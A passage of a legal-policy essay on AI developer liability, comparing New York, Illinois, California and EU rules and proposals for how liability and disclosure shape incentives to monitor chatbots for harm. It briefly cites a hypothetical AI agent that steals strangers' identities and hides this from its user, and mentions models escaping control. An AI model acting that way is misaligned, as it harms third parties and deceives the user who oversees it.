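The law limits this incentive by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical incidents. A company that promised to monitor its models and then stopped would violate the law even if it never discovered an incident. But each company writes its own framework, so it can promise less monitoring in the first place.

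New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it did. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by declining to draw a conclusion from such facts. It could still argue that it hadn't learned of a flag that nobody had read, which raises the same uncertainty about notice as in an injury case.

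Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, uses the same 72-hour test. It also takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 it requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer may not tie payment to the results. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, New York and California account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

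An outside auditor will compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, which makes it riskier for the developer to neglect its own monitoring. But the audit doesn't set a minimum standard for harm checks, so a developer could pass by following a modest framework.

All three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, extended this exemption to auditors' notes held by the state. But such an exemption doesn't normally protect the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. New York's act expressly preserves existing rights and remedies, so a plaintiff could ask for the report in discovery. Developers in these states therefore have to create a dated record of serious incidents but get no liability protection for doing so.

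Few chatbot injuries would qualify as critical incidents. These laws mostly concern single events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model, for example, helped create a biological weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped control. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified, even if OpenAI had believed in 2025 that an attack was coming.

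Since that shooting, critics of OpenAI have called for laws that would make AI companies report violent threats to the police. A law that covered only known threats would leave companies free not to look. If they also had to report threats that a reasonable check would have found, not looking would no longer protect them, but they might send the police large numbers of harmless conversations to be safe.

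Federal law already uses the narrower wording for child sexual abuse material. An online service must report such material to a national clearinghouse once it has actual knowledge of it, but doesn't have to search for it. In 2023 Meta's services made more than 30 million reports, while Apple made 267. The law can't explain the whole gap, because the services differ in many ways, including how much they encrypt. But the reports show that a duty triggered by knowledge doesn't necessarily stop a company from searching, and that such a law leaves much to each company's choice.

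### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has moved further towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member countries to write it into national law. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless or knew about the defect.

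A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. The damage can include medically recognized psychological harm. A developer can't escape liability by saying it never checked for suicidal users. A good check helps the developer because it makes the product safer.

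The directive also lets an injured person with a plausible claim ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Many European countries have nothing like American discovery. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and if the company refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. European courts could therefore see flags and traces more often.

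A company with no flags has none to refuse to disclose, but a second presumption in the directive makes this less of an advantage. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. It can likewise presume causation. The company can try to rebut either presumption, and good records of how its system behaved make that easier. Suppose an expert shows that a chatbot probably encourages self-harm in long conversations. A developer that had checked thousands of such conversations might be able to prove otherwise, but without those checks it would have little evidence to offer.

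Knowledge still matters in one defense, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. As with California's rule on failure to warn, the test includes what other people had discovered, so the defense is of little use for familiar dangers. For a new danger, the manufacturer's own research could defeat the defense by showing that the defect was discoverable, so the manufacturer still has a small incentive to avoid such research. Countries may choose not to allow the defense.

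European courts also rarely award punitive damages, so a developer that ignores a flag risks a much smaller increase in damages than it would in the United States. One of Ramakrishnan's two reasons for calling strict liability a partial cure therefore doesn't apply there.

It is less clear whether the directive covers a chatbot's words. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer containing a fatal dose is like that column. The injured user would reply that the software was defective because it failed to respond to signs of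 danger, much as Megan Garcia argued in Florida.

Claims outside the directive remain under each country's own law, which often requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

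The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. A duty to track incidents implies that the developer has to look for them, unlike California's duty to report what a developer discovers.

The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers liability or a penalty | Effect on harm checks |
|---|---|---|
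| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (in force) | Intending certain harms | Slightly rewarding, because it excuses violations found through testing, but only in suits by the state |
| California SB 243, rules for minors (in force) | Knowing that a user is a minor and not following the extra rules | Costly for checks that estimate age |
| California SB 243, suicide protocol (in force) | Running a companion chatbot without the protocol | Rewarding |
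| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Lack of reasonable care, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Rewarding, though ignored flags remain useful evidence |
| Rhode Island H 5224 and H 8052 (bills) | Model conduct that would be wrongful in a person | Rewarding, but under H 8052 only up to the human standard |
| RISE Act (federal bill) | Recklessness, or harm after failing to disclose a discovered flaw within 30 days | Rewarding before release, somewhat costly afterwards |
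| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled bill) | Causing a catastrophe intentionally or recklessly, or losing immunity by not publishing safety documents | Costly if the developer doesn't act on a flag |
| California AB 316 (in force) | Nothing new; it removes the defense that the AI acted autonomously | Neutral |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Not reporting a discovered incident, or breaking the developer's own framework | Costly where the framework promises little monitoring, otherwise rewarding |
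| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not reporting after learning facts that support a reasonable belief, or breaking the framework | Close to neutral |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | As in New York, with yearly audits from 2028 | Slightly rewarding once audits begin |
| Duty to report threats to the police (proposed) | Not reporting a known threat | Costly, unless the law also requires companies to look |
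| EU Product Liability Directive (products sold after December 9, 2026) | A defect that causes harm | Rewarding, with a small exception for research into unknown dangers |

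## Legal rules that would stop penalizing harm checks

Legislators, judges and scholars have suggested several ways to keep a developer from being worse off because it checked for harm. Each has to deal with two very different kinds of flag. In the painkiller example, the first chatbot wrote that its user "may" be at risk, and no employee saw the sentence. The chatbot probably writes the same about thousands of people who are in no danger. Now suppose another user types his former wife's name and address and says he will shoot her tonight. A classifier flags the message, an employee reads it within the hour, and nobody calls the police. The user shoots and wounds her, and she sues.

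Both companies have a flag on file. If the law punishes the first company for having one, developers have a reason not to build models that check for harm, but few people would want the law to excuse the second company.

### A Good Samaritan rule

American states have Good Samaritan laws, which generally protect people who give emergency aid from liability for honest mistakes. Congress also used "Good Samaritan" in the heading of Section 230(c). Henderson and colleagues would use Section 230(c)(2) to protect AI developers' good-faith efforts to remove false speech. A legislature could extend this protection to all harm checks.

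A court would first ask whether the developer would have been liable without the check, and neither the check nor anything it flagged would change the answer. An injured user could therefore still sue over a careless design, and a company would gain no protection by never checking.

A Good Samaritan rule would stop the law from penalizing checks by removing the extra liability that a flag creates. In the earlier arithmetic, a check saved its developer money only if plaintiffs won at least 31% of the cases without a flag. If a flag no longer helped plaintiffs, that threshold would fall to about 14%. But under a pure knowledge rule, developers would still have no reason to run checks, because a developer that doesn't check pays nothing, while one that does has to pay for the check.

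It could also protect the company whose employee read the threat. Without the classifier, nobody there would have known about the former wife, so the company would not have been liable. The dissenters in *Doe v. AOL* objected to a similar result. European platform law avoids this result by protecting companies for searching but not for what they find, so a company can still be penalized for a flag.

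A legislature could instead end the protection once an employee learns of a specific, imminent threat to an identifiable person. The former wife would still have to show that the company owed her a duty, but the company couldn't use the Good Samaritan rule as a defense. However, a company could keep its protection by making sure that no employee ever read a flag. To prevent this, the statute could require prompt human review of the most serious flags as a condition of good faith. That requirement seems reasonable, since messages that give a name, an address and a time are probably rare.

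### An objective test with a safe harbor

Henderson and colleagues' other proposal is a modified form of negligence that would judge AI defamation by standard practice instead of state of mind. They also want a list of best practices to be developed, with a safe harbor for companies that follow it.

Henderson and colleagues' suggestions include using human feedback in training and limiting what a model says about especially sensitive subjects, much as the law limits how drug companies promote their products. They also suggest that a search engine that claims to report what is on the internet should not rely purely on a generative model. Developers might also have to correct a persistent error after someone complains about it. This duty would depend on the developer knowing about the error, but the complaint would provide that knowledge, so a developer couldn't avoid it by not checking. They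 warn that people could abuse such a system to suppress true information about themselves.

If lawmakers extended this approach to physical injuries, knowing nothing about its user would no longer protect the second company in the painkiller example. But standard practice may not be good enough. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes this argument against a 2024 proposal by Anthropic, under which developers would share liability for a catastrophe if it resulted partly from their safety plans falling short of best practices. Anthropic itself, in a letter to California lawmakers, called best practices in AI safety "the subject of original scientific research". With a safe harbor, the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* could also have won by pointing out that most of the industry had no radios.

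The opposite worry is that the protection wouldn't last. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball expects courts to gradually weaken a similar safe harbor, as they have weakened other limits on liability. He does like that it would let a startup ignore the best practices if it had a better idea, and rely on insurance for whatever went wrong.

For harm checks, the first problem is more serious, because companies would probably help to write the standards. A standard that required a classifier but no particular response to a flag would protect the first company from liability for giving out the dose. A better standard would set targets for the response, such as how often a chatbot must withhold the information and offer help in simulated crises. A body independent of the developers could raise the targets as the technology improved. The standard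 would then protect a developer that met the targets when its system occasionally failed, but not a company that ignored an explicit threat.

### Strict liability

Weil's solution is strict liability, which the law already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. He doubts that negligence law would work as well because courts ask narrow questions. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. He expects them to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have released the system at all. Under strict liability, whether the developer owed compensation would not depend on either question or on what the developer knew.

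In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) is particularly concerned with people who never chose to use the product. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities and hides this from the user. The victims can't respond by switching to a competitor, and they might be unable to identify a precaution that would have protected them, as ordinary negligence law requires. Weil helped design the Rhode Island legislation to cover such cases.

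The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposes the latest version of that legislation, arguing that the original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how others use its model. This is a fair complaint about models that people download and modify. But some developers could get more visibility, and strict liability would give them a reason to seek it.

A broader objection is that strict liability could discourage useful products. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes the argument for applying it to all AI harms as a siren song. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer would pay for all the harm its model did but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose answers about medication are worth $20 million a year to users and earn the developer $3 million. If injuries and the harm check together cost the developer $4 million, as in the earlier example, it will stop giving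 those answers, and society will lose answers worth much more than they cost.

Weil replies that governments should use grants, tax credits and prizes to reward valuable AI development, instead of letting developers impose risks on other people for free. That would work well for medical research, but a government would probably find it harder to calculate a subsidy for each kind of question a chatbot answers.

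Ramakrishnan proposes a way to get some of the benefit of strict liability within negligence law. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer without further evidence that the developer had been careless. A company would then gain much less by having no flags, since plaintiffs could win without using flags as evidence. This would be less useful in the painkiller case, because giving the correct answer to a medical question isn't an obvious malfunction. But Ramakrishnan argues that courts should not rule out liability where a model gives a suicidal user dangerous information and its developer lacked readily available monitoring that would have detected the user's distress.

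The other difficulty is that a developer's knowledge can trigger punitive damages even under strict liability. Weil's version of these damages doesn't require recklessness, but it is meant for the risk of a catastrophe too large to insure against, which one user's overdose doesn't reveal. Traditional punitive damages would remain available, and the first company's trace could help prove recklessness. A legislature that adopted strict liability could specify that an automated flag alone doesn't prove recklessness, while still allowing punitive damages against a company whose employee had read a specific threat.

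Strict liability might not help the former wife. It makes a company pay for harm its product causes, and if the chatbot only received the threat, it didn't cause the shooting. She claims the company should have called the police, and that claim depends on whether the company had a duty to protect her.

### Keeping the results of checks out of court

Another approach leaves liability rules unchanged but limits the evidence that plaintiffs can use. The most relevant American example comes from lending. A bank can test itself for discrimination by sending Black and white testers with similar finances to ask about a mortgage and comparing how its staff treat them. Since 1996, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has generally prevented applicants and government agencies from obtaining the results of such tests or using them in a discrimination case. If the bank finds a likely violation, it keeps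 this privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action. It also loses the privilege if it uses the results to defend itself.

The privilege doesn't cover information already in the bank's loan files, so if a legislature copied the rule for AI, it would exclude most reasoning traces. A developer's staff do much the same as the bank's testers when they pose as suicidal teenagers to see how a chatbot responds. But a trace that a model writes while answering a real customer is more like a note added to a loan file.

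Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone who falls on a broken step can't use the owner's later repair to prove that the owner was negligent or that the step was defective. Likewise, if the second company added a harm check after the overdose, the user couldn't use that to prove that the chatbot had needed one. The rule should also reduce Henderson and colleagues' concern that new safety training will prove what a developer knew, but only in suits over injuries that happened before the training.

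The rule has large exceptions. If the company denies that a precaution was feasible, a plaintiff can use the repair to show that it was. Plaintiffs can also still ask for the records in discovery. Many courts allow evidence from a company's investigation of an accident, even when they exclude the repair that followed. California's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's similar rule doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, which several plaintiffs have brought against OpenAI there. Neither rule covers a trace written before the injury, because both apply only to later repairs.

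Companies have also asked courts to recognize a general privilege for self-critical analysis. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings from a malpractice plaintiff because doctors might not criticize one another candidly if lawyers could read what they said. Most courts have refused to extend this idea far. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit declined to protect routine safety reviews that a cruise line had held before a worker's injury, because it thought companies would hold such reviews anyway, partly to avoid accidents and lawsuits. The argument for protecting a model's reasoning trace is even weaker than the cruise line's, because the chance that a lawyer might read the trace doesn't make the model less candid unless the developer trains it to be.

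A legislature could create a new privilege that covers traces. This would remove the part of the incentive that comes from discovery, but it would also deprive injured people of useful evidence. In the earlier causation example, the plaintiff could win only with the flag, so withholding it would reverse the result.

The lending rule suggests a compromise in which the painkiller user would still have the conversation, as a rejected borrower still has the loan file, and could ask an expert whether a decent monitor would have noticed the danger. The privilege would require corrective action, so a company that read an explicit threat and did nothing would lose it. Even so, a privilege makes more sense for tests and long-term studies than for traces. Developers have the strongest incentive to avoid that research, and keeping it out of court wouldn't hide what happened to the person suing.

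### Duties to investigate

None of these rules requires a developer to look for harm. Ramakrishnan considers several ways for legislatures to increase liability for developers that remain ignorant of risks or precautions. A developer that injured someone could owe extra damages if it had not hired independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for the same failure. The law could also penalize a developer for not taking a precaution that at least one comparable company had taken, if that precaution might have prevented the catastrophe.

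Ramakrishnan still wants the law to require investigation before anyone gets hurt, with independent inspectors. One reason is that a company facing a judgment it can't pay may take even larger risks in the hope of earning enough to pay it. In 2024 Ramakrishnan thought detailed regulation might be premature, but changed position as models began to develop highly dangerous capabilities.

If the law requires a check, a developer can no longer save money by skipping it, and its competitors will have similar records. This removes the incentive to stay ignorant more directly than any liability rule. Some developers would still be tempted to install a poor check that rarely flagged anything. An inspector could catch this by running 1,000 simulated conversations between the chatbot and people in crisis, then counting how many the check flagged and how many ended with an offer of help.

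The inspectors would need to be independent, which may be difficult to arrange. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of AI companies founded many of the leading outside testing organizations, that some of these founders probably still own shares in their old employers, and that the organizations depend on the companies for access to the models. Ramakrishnan raises this as a problem for plaintiffs who need expert witnesses, but it would affect inspections too. Giving inspectors a legal right of access would solve the part of the problem that comes from depending on the companies for access.

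### Certification in return for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary inspection of AI developers. A government commission would license private organizations to write safety standards and certify the developers that met them. Each developer could choose its certifier, which would audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over harm from someone else's misuse of its models.

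Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also imagines someone selling spring water that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything people later do with their minds. The telephone comparison is weaker when a chatbot helps plan a crime, because a phone company doesn't write the fraudster's script.

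Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that regulation should encourage, so a certifier could require harm checks. But developers would lose their protection for conduct that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and a flag can help to prove recklessness, as with the immunity bills in Congress and Illinois. The difference is that a developer whose certifier required monitoring couldn't avoid this risk by turning off its monitor, so it would have to act on serious flags.

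Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But the commission might hesitate to use such a drastic power, especially if most of the industry had chosen the same certifier. As an alternative, Ball suggests weaker protection, such as a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. Courts could then correct a certifier's mistakes.

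### The two cases under each rule

The table assumes that each rule applies by itself and covers physical injuries.

| Rule | The painkiller trace that nobody read | The threat that an employee read |
|---|---|---|
| Good Samaritan rule | The company is liable only if it would have been liable without the check | The company is protected unless the statute has an exception for known, imminent threats |
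| Safe harbor for standard practice | The company is liable if its response to flags was below standard | The company loses its protection if standard practice was to call the police |
| Strict liability | The company owes compensation if the chatbot caused the injury; the trace could add punitive damages | The rule probably doesn't apply if the chatbot only received the threat |
| Privilege modeled on fair lending | The jury probably sees both the conversation and the trace | The company has no privilege, because it took no corrective action |
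| Duty to investigate | The company has met a duty to check, but may have broken a duty to reduce the risk | The company is in breach if the duty includes acting on what it finds |
| Ball's certification | The protection probably doesn't apply, because the user harmed nobody else | The protection fails if ignoring the threat was reckless |

Some of these rules would work better together. Suppose a legislature required harm checks and provided that an automated flag alone could not prove recklessness. The first company in the painkiller example would still have to explain why its chatbot gave out the dose after writing the warning, and would owe compensation if a jury found the response unreasonable. But the warning alone would not expose it to punitive damages. The second company would break the law by not checking. The company that read the threat could face punitive damages if it owed the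 former wife a duty, because the evidence against it would include an employee's decision.

The hardest case is between these two. Suppose the classifier gave the threat its highest score, but the message was still in a queue behind thousands of others when the man fired. No employee knew about it, although the company had all the information it needed to call the police. Counting only what employees know would give the company a reason to hire fewer reviewers, while counting every flag as soon as software creates it would give the company a reason to make its classifier less sensitive. A statute could instead treat the company as knowing about its most serious flags after a fixed time, perhaps an hour, and let outside inspectors test whether the classifier puts the right messages in that category.
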